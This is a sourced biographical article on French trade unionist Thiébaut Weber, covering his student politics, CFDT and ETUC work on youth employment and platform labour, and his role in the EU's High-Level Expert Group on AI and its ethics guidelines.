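# Thiébaut Weber: from French student and trade-union politics to the European Trade Union Confederation and the EU's AI expert group

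## How did Thiébaut Weber move from student politics into the trade unions?

Thiébaut Weber, born in Mulhouse in 1982, is a French trade unionist who worked on technology and employment at European level. The Brussels think tank Bruegel lists him in *External speakers* as a member of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and a former confederal secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), a post to which he was elected in 2015. His columns on artificial intelligence and online platforms are on *Thiébaut Weber*, his author page at the magazine Social Europe.

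Three organisations shaped Weber's career before 2015. The Fédération des associations générales étudiantes (FAGE), founded in 1989, is a student-run national federation of French student associations. It now has about 2,000 member associations, according to the European Students' Union's *France*. The Confédération française démocratique du travail (CFDT) is one of France's largest trade-union confederations. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), founded in 1973, represents national confederations such as the CFDT at EU level. It had 90 member organisations in 39 countries when the European Transport Workers' Federation published its press release *Seeking guarantees for the Youth Guarantee!*

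### From Mulhouse to the FAGE

The fullest account of his early career is the ETUC's *Thiébaut Weber*, a short, undated CV on the confederation's website. The CV still lists a job at the CFDT as his current one. Later biographies draw heavily on it. For instance, openDemocracy's *Thiébaut Weber* gives the same dates in nearly the same words, so it does not independently confirm the CV.

Weber studied history at the Université de Haute-Alsace in Mulhouse from 2001 to 2004. The French text of his CV gives his qualification as a "baccalauréat", the French school-leaving examination, which is probably a mistranslation of "bachelor's degree". He had an office job in Milan in 2002, then worked in production as an agency temp at MacDermid Graphic Arts in Cernay in 2003 and at the Peugeot-Citroën plant in Mulhouse in 2003–2004. In 2006 he worked for an assistance company.

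In 2005 Weber became president of the Association fédérative des étudiants du Haut-Rhin, the student federation for the département that includes Mulhouse. He was president of the FAGE from 2006 to 2008.

Weber came to the CFDT from outside its own student network. In a dissertation written while Weber led the FAGE, Pageaut (2007) identifies a different group, the Confédération étudiante, as the student organisation close to the CFDT. Neither the CV nor his later interview with a CFDT magazine explains who recruited him.

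### The 2007 university law

The main political event of his FAGE presidency was a reform of university autonomy. The law of 10 August 2007 gave universities new powers over their budgets and staff, according to a summary by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Students had a direct stake in the bill because it also changed how universities governed themselves. According to the Senate committee's report on the bill, *projet de loi relatif aux libertés des universités* (Dupont, 2007), governing boards would shrink from between 30 and 60 members to between 20 and 30. Students, who had held 20 to 25% of the seats, would have three to five, or roughly a sixth, and would share those with people in continuing education.

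Weber gave evidence to the Senate committee as FAGE president, and the leaders of rival student organisations also testified. Dupont lists the witnesses but not what they argued. The government had asked only for a vice-president in charge of student matters, but the committee then proposed that a student should hold at least one vice-presidency of each university's council for studies and student life. Student organisations had reason to like that amendment, but the report does not attribute it to the FAGE.

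The closest thing to a FAGE position on the bill is a reported walkout from a meeting of the CNESER, the national advisory council on higher education, which discussed the bill on 22 June 2007. SNESUP's *Echec du gouvernement au CNESER du 22 juin*, a hostile account by a lecturers' union, says the council protested against the rushed timetable and against consultations held without a draft. According to Soninkara's *Affectation des chercheurs dans les universités*, the council condemned the bill by 35 votes to 15, with five abstentions, and the FAGE's representatives then left along with those of the CFDT, the student union UNEF and two other union organisations. This is weak evidence, since Soninkara's text is a polemic against the reform reposted on a forum. Even if the account is right, the FAGE could have walked out over the procedure without opposing autonomy as such.

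Weber's comments the following year suggest that he found the law acceptable. When he told deputies how the state should evaluate universities, he pointed to the missions listed in the education code and said they seemed fair and relevant. The list came partly from the 2007 reform. The government's bill had added career guidance, and Dupont's committee had proposed adding the construction of a European area of higher education. Weber also thought that the new renewable four-year terms for university presidents would allow them to plan.

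### The parliamentary hearing of May 2008

Those remarks come from the Assemblée nationale's *Allocation des moyens des universités* (2008), the official record of a hearing on 28 May 2008. A group of deputies from the finance committee was examining how the state divided money between universities, and Weber answered the questions they had sent him.

State funding consisted mainly of a yearly operating grant and a four-year contract between the ministry and each university. A formula known as the San Remo criteria set each university's theoretical grant. Weber defended the formula but attacked the way the ministry applied it. He said that universities received on average only 80% of their theoretical grant, and that neither they nor the ministry still believed in the system. Poitiers could not have paid even its heating bills from its 2007 grant. The record contains no source for the 80%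 figure, and no deputy questioned it.

He also wanted the formula to include the number of students on scholarships and the size of the university, since a university with 6,000 students cannot spread the cost of buildings and shared services as widely as one with 40,000. He thought it logical to count the students enrolled in courses and not just those registered with the administration. But he did not want a university to lose money because its students failed. He argued that the state should pay for work to prevent failure, and that the contract part of the funding could reflect the number of students who had passed the baccalauréat at least a year late, since they were the most likely to fail.

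He opposed paying different rates for different fields of study. He said staffing could vary widely even within one field, and gave the example of English and Russian in the same arts faculty.

The rapporteur, Alain Claeys, asked only whether the FAGE supported the new groupings of universities and research bodies. Weber said it did, and that it also supported outright mergers, including that of Strasbourg's three universities. But he warned that Mulhouse, which did less research than Strasbourg but taught its first-cycle students well, risked ending up on the margins beside a university "mastodonte". He did not mention that he had studied at Mulhouse himself. The concern was still reasonable, and he had applied the same reasoning to the groupings in general, which he feared would open a funding gap between universities that joined and those that did not.

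### Youth work at the CFDT

Weber's CV gives two dates for his start at the CFDT. Its opening paragraph dates his start to 2007, as a youth delegate, but its table lists his job with the confederation's youth section as running from 2008 to 2014. Both parliamentary records list him as president of the FAGE, in July 2007 and again in late May 2008, and the CV also ends his presidency in 2008. He could have held both roles for a time, but no record shows that he did. It is more likely that he joined the CFDT's staff in 2008, after leaving the FAGE, and that the 2007 date is an error that later biographies copied.

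Weber joined the CFDT, one of the few French unions with an established structure for young workers. *Quelles politiques syndicales en direction des jeunes travailleurs*, a study of union policies towards the young, lists the CFDT, the CGT and Force ouvrière as the confederations where such structures were most firmly established, but describes even their structures as fragile and short of legitimacy.

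The best source for his thinking in this period is an interview in Fep magazine (2010), published that June by the CFDT's federation for private education. Asked whether there was a typically "young" form of commitment, Weber replied that young people commit themselves no less than their elders, but differently. He said they prefer associations to unions and like projects with an end date and a visible result. He put this down to the labour market, because people with chaotic routes into work have little room for full-time activism. He also expected the new habits to last, so unions could not wait for young people to grow into the old ones.

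The same issue of the magazine contains evidence against Weber's "no less" claim. Its main article cites a 2003 study by Frédéric Poncet, based on a survey by the French statistics office, which found that people under 30 were less inclined to activism because they were busy finding their place in society. Poncet expected the shortfall to continue past the age of 30. Weber, who gave no participation figures, also expected the pattern to persist but did not consider it a decline.

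Weber cited a CFDT survey of 1,000 young people, carried out in May 2009 at a rally of the Jeunesse ouvrière chrétienne (JOC), a Christian movement of young workers. Asked what they expected from a union, 48% said advice and 31% said defence and support in their careers. 26% said they did not know what unions do. Weber pointed out that the JOC is an activist organisation, so young people in general probably knew even less about unions.

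That caution is sound, but he applied it only to the last figure. People at a JOC rally may also want different things from a union than others their age, yet he used their answers to conclude that young people most wanted help with their careers. The conclusion also depends on counting "advice" as career help, though some who chose it may have wanted advice about a dispute with an employer.

He recommended that the CFDT start by being useful to young people. They feared having to sacrifice a career or a private life to the cause, he said, and would find it easier to become active later if the union had first given them practical help. He linked this to the CFDT's idea of a "syndicalisme d'adhérents", a unionism built around ordinary members. After helping individuals, he thought, the union had to give their needs a collective outlet. In the federation that published the interview, only 11%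 of members were under 35, and a recent meeting for young members had drawn about ten people.

The magazine gave his title as "secrétaire confédéral CFDT", with responsibility for the union's demands on youth. His later post in Brussels had a similar title but a different rank, because the ETUC's congress elects its confederal secretaries, who belong to the leadership alongside the president and general secretary (*Composition et organisation de la CES*). At the CFDT the title appears to belong to policy staff at headquarters, which would make the 2010 post a staff job. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), on which unions hold seats, lists one CFDT member as "secrétaire confédéral" (*Albert Ritzenthaler*) and another as "secrétaire national" (*Thierry Cadart*). Weber's CV fits this distinction, because his next job was as political adviser to the "secrétaire national".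 The word "confédéral" alone doesn't indicate rank, since the CFDT's treasurer also has it in the list of national leaders in Syndicalisme Hebdo (2022). This reading is based on how the CFDT and the council use the titles, without a formal definition from the union.

### The ETUC Youth Committee and the Youth Guarantee

From 2011 to 2013 Weber was also president of the ETUC Youth Committee, which represents the young members of the confederation's affiliated unions. Youth unemployment was very high in these years. In *Europe* (2012), a statement from April of that year, the ETUC put it at 5.5 million people, or 22.4%, up from 15% at the start of the crisis. Among other measures, the ETUC called for a "Youth Guarantee for Decent work", with stable contracts and decent wages, and for training or a job within a set period. The statement does not name Weber, and his part in drafting it is unknown.

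The EU launched its own Youth Guarantee in 2013. Under the scheme, everyone under 25 should get a good offer of a job, an apprenticeship, a traineeship or further education within four months of leaving school or losing work.

While still employed by the CFDT, Weber took a master's degree in the planning and management of jobs and skills at the Université de Paris 1 between 2012 and 2014. The subject was close to the career questions he had talked about in 2010. In 2014 he left youth work to become the CFDT's political adviser on international and European affairs. He had by then spent two years in an ETUC role, and he moved to Brussels in 2015.

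One later appearance seems to contradict the CV's end date for his Youth Committee presidency. The ETF's *EU Trade Unions seek assurances for the Youth Guarantee!* describes a meeting on Thursday 21 January between Marianne Thyssen, the European commissioner for employment, and union "youth representatives", with Weber listed first. The ETF gave no year, but 21 January fell on a Thursday only in 2016 during Thyssen's term, and the delegation was asking for money beyond 2016.

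By then Weber was no longer the committee's president. On 15 December 2015 it had elected Tom Vrijens, a youth officer from the Belgian union ACV-CSC, who thanked Salvatore Marra in the announcement for his work in the preceding term (ETUC, 2015). Vrijens attended the meeting as the new president, while Weber, whose duties as confederal secretary included young workers, represented the ETUC's leadership. The ETF used one label for all eight delegates.

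They told Thyssen that the Youth Guarantee was still necessary, with youth unemployment above 22% across the EU and at 53% in Spain on the 2014 figures. They complained that many governments had implemented it badly and were not spending the available funds. They also wanted unions to help design and monitor the national schemes, and they called for more public money in the EU's investment plan to create jobs. These were the delegation's joint demands, and the ETF did not record what Weber himself said to the commissioner. He later made the case for the scheme in a column of his own.

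## What did he do as confederal secretary of the ETUC?

Weber was a confederal secretary for one term, from October 2015 to May 2019. The ETUC's policies in those years came from its member unions, and the policy texts do not name their drafters, so his own part is easier to see in his columns than in the ETUC's decisions.

### The post and the Paris congress

The congress is the ETUC's highest authority and meets every four years. It elects the secretariat, which consists of the general secretary, two deputies and the confederal secretaries. Under the ETUC's constitution (ETUC, 2015), member organisations put candidates forward, the general secretary proposes a list, and the Executive Committee presents it to the congress. Member organisations may still propose changes before the delegates vote by secret ballot.

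Between congresses, the Executive Committee, where national confederations hold most of the seats, decides the ETUC's positions. The secretariat prepares the committee's documents, sets up working groups and organises the ETUC's representations to the EU institutions. The general secretary is the official spokesperson, but confederal secretaries also speak publicly on their own subjects.

A confederal secretary cannot bargain for national unions. Even in talks with the European employers' organisations, the Executive Committee chooses the delegation and sets its mandate. These decisions and approval of the result require the support of two-thirds of the representatives from the organisations directly concerned.

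Weber was elected confederal secretary at the ETUC congress in Paris, held from 29 September to 2 October 2015. Before it opened, the ETUC's *European Trade Unions elect new leadership* (2015) listed 509 voting delegates. Agence Europe's *ETUC presents its future management team* (2015) reported one candidate for each post. Luca Visentini of Italy became general secretary and Rudy De Leeuw of Belgium president, with Veronica Nilsson of Sweden and Peter Scherrer of Germany as deputy general secretaries. Weber's fellow confederal secretaries were Liina Carr of Estonia, Esther Lynch of Ireland and Montserrat Mir Roca of Spain.

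The vote shares come from *Crònica del 3er i 4t dia de congrés*, a report on the congress by the Catalan union CCOO. Weber received 93.6%, the second-highest share among the four confederal secretaries if the "958%" printed for Lynch means 95.8%. There were no rival candidates, so the figure shows only that few delegates objected to him. Scherrer had the lowest share, 87.3%. He had earlier been an alternative candidate to Visentini, so the contest for the top job seems to have taken place before the congress.

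The candidate list gave Weber's country but not the organisation that nominated him, which was almost certainly the CFDT, where he then worked. CCOO described him as the youngest member of the new team and reported that he made "emancipation" his priority. He wanted to work on training and to help workers, especially young ones, decide their own future. He had told the CFDT magazine something similar in 2010. The Catalan summary of his speech does not mention technology.

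### His portfolio

Bruegel's version of Weber's ETUC biography lists digitalisation, new forms of work and online platforms among his responsibilities. He also covered young workers, education and training, public services and social cohesion. It is unclear when he took on the digital responsibilities.

Weber's first known task at the ETUC was to coordinate its work on "organising", the unions' word for recruiting members and getting them to act together. The ETUC (2015) gave him this role four weeks after the congress, in a resolution on its own reorganisation. The ETUC does not recruit workers itself. It planned to bring together the people responsible for recruitment in its member unions to compare methods and list their common problems. Participation was voluntary. The congress had asked for special efforts to reach young, precarious and migrant workers, among others, which suited Weber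 because he had spent years asking why young people stayed away from unions.

As an ETUC officer, Weber also sat on the Steering Committee, which handles urgent business between Executive Committee meetings. The ETUC (2015) listed him as an ex-officio member, alongside national leaders such as Frances O'Grady of Britain's TUC. Force ouvrière held the French unions' seat for his first two years on the committee, until Weber's own confederation, the CFDT, took it over in October 2017.

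Weber and Scherrer both worked on digitalisation at the ETUC. *EU must actively shape digitalisation*, the ETUC's June 2016 announcement of its main resolution on the subject, quoted Scherrer rather than Weber. Scherrer (2016) also made the ETUC's case that month in a column, *Shaping The New World Of Work*.

### The Youth Guarantee column

In his ETUC-sponsored column for Social Europe, *Youth Guarantee* (18 October 2016), Weber welcomed the European Commission's decision to keep the Youth Guarantee but thought progress was too slow.

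Weber began by comparing the money the Commission had offered, an extra €1 billion for 2017–2020 plus €1 billion from the European Social Fund, with the €21 billion a year that the International Labour Organization thought an effective response would require. To show that the larger sum was affordable, he cited an estimate by the EU agency Eurofound that inaction cost European society €153 billion in a single year, or 1.2% of GDP.

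That comparison is weaker than it looks, because spending €21 billion would not recover the whole €153 billion, and Weber did not estimate how much it would recover. According to his other figures, governments had not spent a third of the €6.4 billion already committed to the Youth Employment Initiative, the EU fund that helped to pay for the scheme. More money would have done little while they could not yet spend what they had. The Commission admitted that programmes had started slowly, so the budget could still have been too small in the long run, but the immediate problem was running the schemes.

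Weber's criticism is much stronger on that point. He cited estimates that the Youth Guarantee had reached only about 40% of its target group. Only 57% of young people outside employment, education and training were registered with public employment services, one of the main ways into the scheme. He also cited a study of five regions in which the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, criticised efforts to reach those who had not registered.

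The Commission gave a more favourable account, saying that 14 million young people had entered national schemes in three years and that the number of young unemployed had fallen by 1.4 million. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said that the Guarantee had brought 9 million into work, training or an apprenticeship. Weber replied that, according to unions, too many of the offers were unpaid internships, short-term placements or insecure jobs. Both accounts could be true, since Juncker's total would include unpaid internships that Weber considered failures. Weber did not say how many offers were poor, but the quality criteria he demanded, which only a few countries had set, would have made it possible to count them.

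Youth unemployment had fallen from 24.4% in 2013 to 18.9% in mid-2016, but Weber wrongly described the second figure as the share of young people without work. An unemployment rate covers only people who are working or looking for work, so it leaves out most full-time students. The share of all young people who were unemployed was considerably lower.

Weber was also impatient with employers. In June 2013 their European organisations had signed an agreement with the ETUC to support the Guarantee, yet the Commission called their commitment "rather limited". He thought they could not complain of "skills mismatches" while making little effort to hire and train the young. An employer might fairly defend a single hiring decision by saying that supporting a public scheme does not oblige a firm to hire people who lack the skills it needs, but that is a poor defence for refusing to train anyone.

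Weber accepted that the Guarantee could not solve youth unemployment by itself and that there was no "magic formula".

### The ETUC's policy on digital work

The ETUC had begun working on digital policy before Weber arrived. In June 2015 its Executive Committee asked for a permanent European forum on digitalisation. A year later, after a series of workshops, the committee adopted a full resolution, in which the ETUC (2016) said it shared neither the enthusiasts' nor the sceptics' view of digitalisation.

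The ETUC's main worry was "crowdworking", in which a company splits a job into small tasks and passes them through a platform to a pool of online workers. The ETUC admitted this was still marginal in Europe but said it was growing fast. It objected that platforms ranked workers while workers could not rank employers, and that on many platforms only one of the people who did a task got paid. It wanted an EU framework to stop platforms from avoiding rules on minimum pay, working time, social security and tax. It also called for a directive on privacy at work, because it thought the EU's new data protection regulation did not cover employment in enough detail.

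In December 2016 the ETUC's Executive Committee took up self-employment. *Towards new protection for self-employed workers in Europe* (2017) distinguished bogus self-employment, which disguises an ordinary job, from real self-employment. The committee said unions should fight bogus self-employment and organise people who were really self-employed, who also needed social protection and the right to bargain collectively. It did not want a new legal category between worker and employer. Its plan included a task force, two studies and a campaign in 2018.

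The third resolution, the ETUC's *Resolución de la CES sobre cómo abordar los nuevos retos digitales* (October 2017), dealt with platforms directly. It listed the methods that unions were trying and named them after cities. In London they went to court, in Vienna and Cologne they set up works councils inside platform companies, and in Copenhagen they sought talks that could lead to collective agreements. The ETUC's main proposal was an EU legal framework. It suggested that, while the Commission waited, national authorities could presume that a platform worker was an employee unless there was proof of genuine self-employment.

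In March 2019, two months before Weber's term ended, the ETUC's Executive Committee used *A Fairer Labour Market for Europe* (2019) to reaffirm the 2016 and 2017 demands. It also promised to keep supporting the Youth Guarantee.

Weber's name does not appear in any of these four resolutions. Given his duties, he probably worked on at least some of them, most likely the one on the self-employed, which was largely about organising. But the Executive Committee adopted them, so they are better evidence of the ETUC's policy than of his views.

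### The platform column

The October 2017 resolution announced a meeting with platforms for January 2018. Weber already favoured such a meeting. He wrote that unions should give platform entrepreneurs a chance in *Trade Unions Are Ready To Tackle The Digital Challenge* (2017), a general column on digitalisation published by Social Europe that October.

The meeting took place in Brussels on 23 January 2018. The ETUC organised it with its research institute, the ETUI, and a French network called Sharers and Workers. In *Starting a European Dialogue on the Platform Economy* (2018), the ETUC noted that people often saw unions and platforms as opponents and said it wanted to try a more cooperative approach.

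In *Time For A European Dialogue On The Platform Economy*, a column dated 7 March, Weber (2018) called for regular talks between unions and platform operators on pay and conditions. The ETUC also sponsored this column. He wrote that about 100 people had come to the January meeting, including platform entrepreneurs, workers and academics, and that some of the workers were angry about the lack of dialogue. He reported remarks from only two participants, a member of the European Parliament who wanted action and a Danish trade unionist, and did not say which companies had attended or what they had said.

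Weber deliberately called the operators "employers" because he thought the conditions they imposed on very many workers were close to those of an ordinary job, but without sick pay, paid holidays or accident insurance. He accepted that some people preferred to be self-employed, and argued that they should keep that status but still have social protection and the right to bargain collectively. Others, in his view, had none of the flexibility of real self-employment and took orders like any employee, so they should have an employment contract. He wanted a broader, EU-wide definition of a worker to cover them.

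This position gave operators a reason to avoid talks with unions. Most platforms treated their workers as self-employed. A company that negotiated pay with a union would be behaving like an employer, and a court might later count that against it. Weber answered only that platforms needed their customers' trust and that good working conditions would help earn it. Some of his examples support him. BZZT, a taxi service in Stockholm, had consulted the Swedish transport union, and the German platform Testbirds had adopted a code of conduct with input from the union IG Metall. But the delivery company Delivery Hero is a poor example of dialogue, because its workers were preparing to go to court for a works council.

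Weber wrote of "thousands" of platform workers who were employees in all but name, but he did not estimate their share of all platform workers. The ETUC had no estimate either. Five months earlier it had conceded that there were few empirical studies, and that it did not know how many people depended on platforms for their whole income and how many were topping up a pension or paying for their studies. Platforms advertised freedom and flexibility. That might be a fair description for someone earning a little extra, and Weber's column does not show that such people were a minority.

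The lack of evidence also gave the Commission a reason to wait. According to the ETUC, it feared that "premature" rules could stifle a young industry. The ETUC replied that waiting might make sense if existing laws, such as the directive on temporary agency work, already covered platforms, but that they did not. This is a good argument for regulating companies that closely control their workers, because the harm to those workers does not depend on the industry's size. It is a weaker argument for applying a single set of rules to every kind of platform.

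Weber also wanted to change how competition law applied to the self-employed. Independent businesses that agree on prices may be forming an illegal cartel, and some national authorities had applied this reasoning to self-employed people who bargained together. He argued that these authorities had misread EU law and that people selling their own labour were nothing like a cartel. The distinction is persuasive, but the law was less clear than he implied. The ETUC itself had called a leading case, brought by a Dutch union, "important (even if ambiguous)".

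Weber's sentence on the authorities' mistake repeats the ETUC's December 2016 resolution almost word for word. He either borrowed the wording or had helped to write it. In both cases the column states ETUC policy under his name, and it is hard to separate his personal opinions from the organisation's.

He also asked the Commission to ensure that a planned directive on transparent and predictable working conditions applied to platforms and protected the self-employed as well. He wanted it to extend a separate initiative, meant to protect small traders from marketplaces such as Amazon, to platforms that sell labour, and to give workers a say in how the platforms' algorithms set prices and conditions.

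Some independent evidence supported his belief that platform workers wanted to organise. *The Platform Economy and Industrial Relations* (Kilhoffer, Lenaerts and Beblavý, 2017), an EU-funded study, found strong evidence that these workers were forming new associations, but this did not show whether they would also join the established unions.

### The Vienna congress

The ETUC's next congress ended in Vienna on 24 May 2019. Visentini won a second term, and the delegates elected three confederal secretaries, one fewer than in 2015, according to ANSA's *ETUC* (2019). Weber was no longer among them. Isabelle Schömann, a labour-law researcher, took over digitalisation, as EFRAG's *Isabelle Schoemann* records. Ludovic Voet, who had led the youth organisation of a Belgian union, took over platform work. He also became responsible for youth policy and for education and training, according to ETUC's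 *Ludovic Voet* (2023).

No known source gives a reason for Weber's departure. The rules normally allow two terms at the same level, so they did not force him out. The congress had elected the CFDT's leader, Laurent Berger, as president (Agence Europe, *Laurent Berger elected President of European Trade Union Confederation*). That may have made it harder for a second person from the CFDT to get a post, but this is only a guess.

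Work on an EU law for platforms began in February 2021, almost two years after Weber had left, with a consultation of unions and employers, according to the European Commission's *Protecting people working through platforms*. The resulting Platform Work Directive of 2024 creates a presumption of employment, so the platform has to prove that a worker is not an employee, according to an ETUC release on Publicnow. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In the ETUC's *Platform work directive must end ‘algorithmic slavery’*, a Polish trade unionist warned that companies were using intermediaries to avoid the directive.

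## What was his part in the EU's AI expert group, and what is known of him since?

Weber was writing about artificial intelligence before the European Commission had an expert group on it. His Social Europe column of 31 October 2017 opens with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity. Weber noted that other experts had repeated the warning, but he neither endorsed nor disputed it. He wrote that for many workers the daily effect of digital technology was "much more pedestrian, if sometimes almost as threatening".

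He had in mind job losses in industry, insecure work without social protection, and employers who could not be held to account. He asked who would be responsible for an AI system's programming if something went wrong. He answered that humans must keep control and be accountable for what robots and AI do. He wanted this adopted as a fundamental ethical principle, with unions and employers agreeing on the rules and applying them.

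Weber used "control" to mean that someone should answer for what a machine does at work, while Hawking warned of machines that people could no longer restrain at all. Making someone answerable would help a worker injured by a robot, but it assumes that somebody can stop the machine, which Hawking doubted. It was reasonable for a trade unionist to concentrate on the workplace, but the column gives no reason to think the larger danger isn't real.

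Weber wanted to avoid a "worst-case scenario" in which robots replaced people on a massive scale, but he did not say how likely that was. The figures he cited were mostly encouraging. Experts expected 1.3 million more data workers in Europe by 2020, and 3D printing was growing by 30% a year. He also cited a World Economic Forum prediction that 65% of children starting primary school would end up in jobs that did not yet exist. Even if that prediction is right, the total number of jobs could rise or fall. Weber called for more research on employment.

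He mainly asked for workers to have a say in how companies introduce robots and digital tools, as they already do in other matters through works councils and seats on company boards. He did not say whether employers would need the workers' agreement or would only have to consult them. He also asked for EU-wide rules for platforms, fair taxes on digital companies, and investment in training, since more than 20% of EU citizens had no digital skills in 2015. He thought some public services, such as health and social care, would always need human contact.

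### The group and its members

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary advisory body. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued in March 2018, asked it for policy recommendations and for ethics guidelines on subjects including the future of work. The group would also steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone. Its work would not bind the Commission. Members received travel expenses but no pay, and had a duty of professional secrecy.

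The call allowed for up to 30 members, but the European Commission appointed 52 from nearly 500 applicants, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The Commission announced the members on 14 June 2018, and the group was due to meet for the first time on 27 June.

The blog post *europa.eu AI* (dinamic1hc, 2018) has a copy of the Commission's member page from July 2018, which lists Weber as "ETUC Confederal Secretary". Many of the other members worked for universities or for companies, including Google, IBM, SAP, BMW and Santander.

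The list supports the ETUC's statement that Weber was the only trade-union representative, since no other entry mentions a union. The closest is Catelijne Muller, listed as an AI expert at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that includes unions, employers and other groups. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science, also knew about work. Employers were much better represented, with members from individual companies and at least four business associations: DIGITALEUROPE, Orgalime, the Federation of German Industries and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance.

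### The Ethics Guidelines

The group published its voluntary "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" in April 2019. The guidelines advise organisations to consult the people an AI system affects, and give the example of informing and consulting workers and letting them participate while the organisation introduces the system. They also mention the unequal power of employers and workers.

In *Workers voice in Commission report on artificial intelligence*, published just before the launch, the ETUC called its own participation "crucial" to getting this need understood. That is plausible, since information, consultation and participation are a standard union demand and Weber was the only person there to speak for the unions. But the group adopted its texts collectively, and no known document shows who proposed the passage. The passage is also weaker than what the ETUC wanted, because the Guidelines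 only recommend participation as good practice, while the ETUC spoke of workers participating in decisions on how AI operates at work.

Weber described "long and sometimes lively discussions" in which some industry representatives and "techno-(over)optimistic members" had pushed the group to underestimate the risks. Yet he called the outcome "a good basis for the development of European AI". He did not identify the members or the risks, perhaps because of the duty of secrecy, though another member was much more specific despite it.

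Weber found AI "exciting and scary". He said it could bring jobs and progress, but it was "too important to be driven only by the profit motive" and needed an "ethical regulatory framework" so that it would serve humanity and not enslave it. He also thought that Europe could gain a competitive advantage from trustworthy AI. A year earlier, he had similarly told the platforms that good working conditions would earn their customers' trust. He offered no evidence in either case that customers would pay for these things. If they reliably did, there would be less need for the regulation he wanted.

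Two versions of the statement differ on what the Commission should do next. On its own page, the ETUC wrote that the Commission should turn the recommendations into "concrete initiatives", and this sentence is outside the quotation from Weber. In the version that a Belgian website, LEF (2019), reposted on 8 April, the wording is "legislation and other initiatives", and the sentence is in quotation marks as Weber's own.

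The repost is more likely to preserve the original wording, because a site that copies a press release has little reason to change a speaker's words, whereas the ETUC could easily have edited its own page later. The ETUC's page has no date that would confirm which wording came first. If "legislation" was the original word, Weber was asking for new law more directly than in the wording on the ETUC's page. Both versions include his call for a regulatory framework, so he wanted more than voluntary guidelines.

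### Metzinger's criticism and the Commission's defence

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who was also a member, gave a harsher account that month in "Ethics washing made in Europe", an op-ed for Der Tagesspiegel. His task in the group had been to help draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as autonomous lethal weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that many industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" had insisted on removing the term "red lines" from the text.

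Metzinger's account is close to Weber's. Both men said the pressure came from industry and from optimists elsewhere in the group. They had very different backgrounds, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the pressure was real. Metzinger also gives an example of a change that resulted from the pressure, which Weber's statement does not.

They were closer on the result than the title of the op-ed suggests. Metzinger was not proud of the compromise but considered it the best text of its kind in the world. His more serious charge was about the purpose of the exercise. In a passage that the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019) quotes, he wrote that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Haggstrom agreed, but he was hardly neutral, since he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use.

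If Metzinger was right about this, the only trade unionist's favourable verdict helped the companies by making voluntary guidelines look like an agreed settlement. Weber treated the guidelines as a first step towards regulation. Which of the two men had the stronger argument depended on whether laws followed.

The group soon moved some way towards Metzinger's position. Its policy recommendations of June 2019 opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. These were again only recommendations, 33 in all, as the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records. But they weaken the argument that industry could keep such subjects out of the group's work altogether.

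Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, took a more favourable view in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She called the Guidelines a "comprehensive framework" and presented them as one step in a longer process towards a suitable system of governance. On that view, it would be unfair to judge them as if they were meant to be final.

The Commission defended the group's membership in January 2022, in reply to a question from the European Parliament. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, said the group's final composition was 50 experts: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). He explained that the Commission needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors because the group had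 to advise on investment and the use of AI as well as on ethics.

That is a good reason to include companies in the group, especially for the investment recommendations, but a poor one for having almost four times as many people from industry as from civil society when the group was writing ethics guidelines. Breton's point about variety could also apply to labour, because workers in a warehouse, a hospital and a bank will encounter AI in different ways. The group had one union representative for all of them.

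Industry still had no majority, with 23 of the group's 50 members. Under the Commission's call, the group was to work by consensus and, if it had to vote, decide by simple majority. Members who voted against a text or abstained could attach their reasons to it. Consensus gives any determined minority some power to soften a text, and industry's minority was large. It also gave Weber some bargaining power, but he would have needed allies to win a vote.

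### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

The Guidelines included a list of questions that organisations could use to check their own AI systems. Organisations tested the list from June to December 2019, and the group presented a final version in July 2020, according to the European Commission. Developers and users of AI could choose whether to fill it in.

Binding rules followed five years later, as Weber had hoped, with the EU's AI Act in 2024. Its preamble refers to the Guidelines as non-binding principles. The act bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but does not cover military systems. It treats AI used to recruit or manage workers as high-risk, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. But it does not give workers the share in decisions that the ETUC had asked for in 2019.

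In its March 2025 resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, the ETUC's Executive Committee complained that the act "lacks workplace-specific protections". This is an overstatement, since the act has rules on recruitment and on informing workers, but the ETUC is right that they fall well short of its demands. It still wants a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work, which it first requested in 2022. The directive would allow workers and their representatives to challenge AI decisions and have them overturned, require employers to involve unions in decisions about AI, and forbid AI systems to process psychological data or personal data unrelated to work.

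The ETUC would like to extend the Platform Work Directive's chapter on algorithmic management to every workplace. In 2018, Weber had asked for platform workers to have a say in how algorithms set their pay and conditions, and the ETUC now makes a similar demand for people in ordinary jobs. The resolution also condemned the Commission's decision to withdraw a planned directive on AI liability. The ETUC said that without the directive, a worker harmed by an AI system would find it harder to get redress, and the blame might fall on the employee operating the system. Weber had asked in his 2017 column who is responsible for a faulty system.

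Isabel Yglesias opposed new rules in a debate reported by the EESC (2025), where she presented a counter-opinion to the committee's own text on AI at work. She accepted that humans should stay in command but argued that EU law had no gaps, citing 116 legislative instruments that covered AI. A critic of the text also said there was little data on how far European workplaces, particularly small firms, had adopted AI.

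The shortage of data is a fair objection to detailed rules for every small business. The count of 116 laws is much less persuasive, because they may still leave out the right a worker needs, such as the right to overturn an automated decision. Both sides say they want people in control, but they disagree about whether existing law and negotiation are enough to ensure that.

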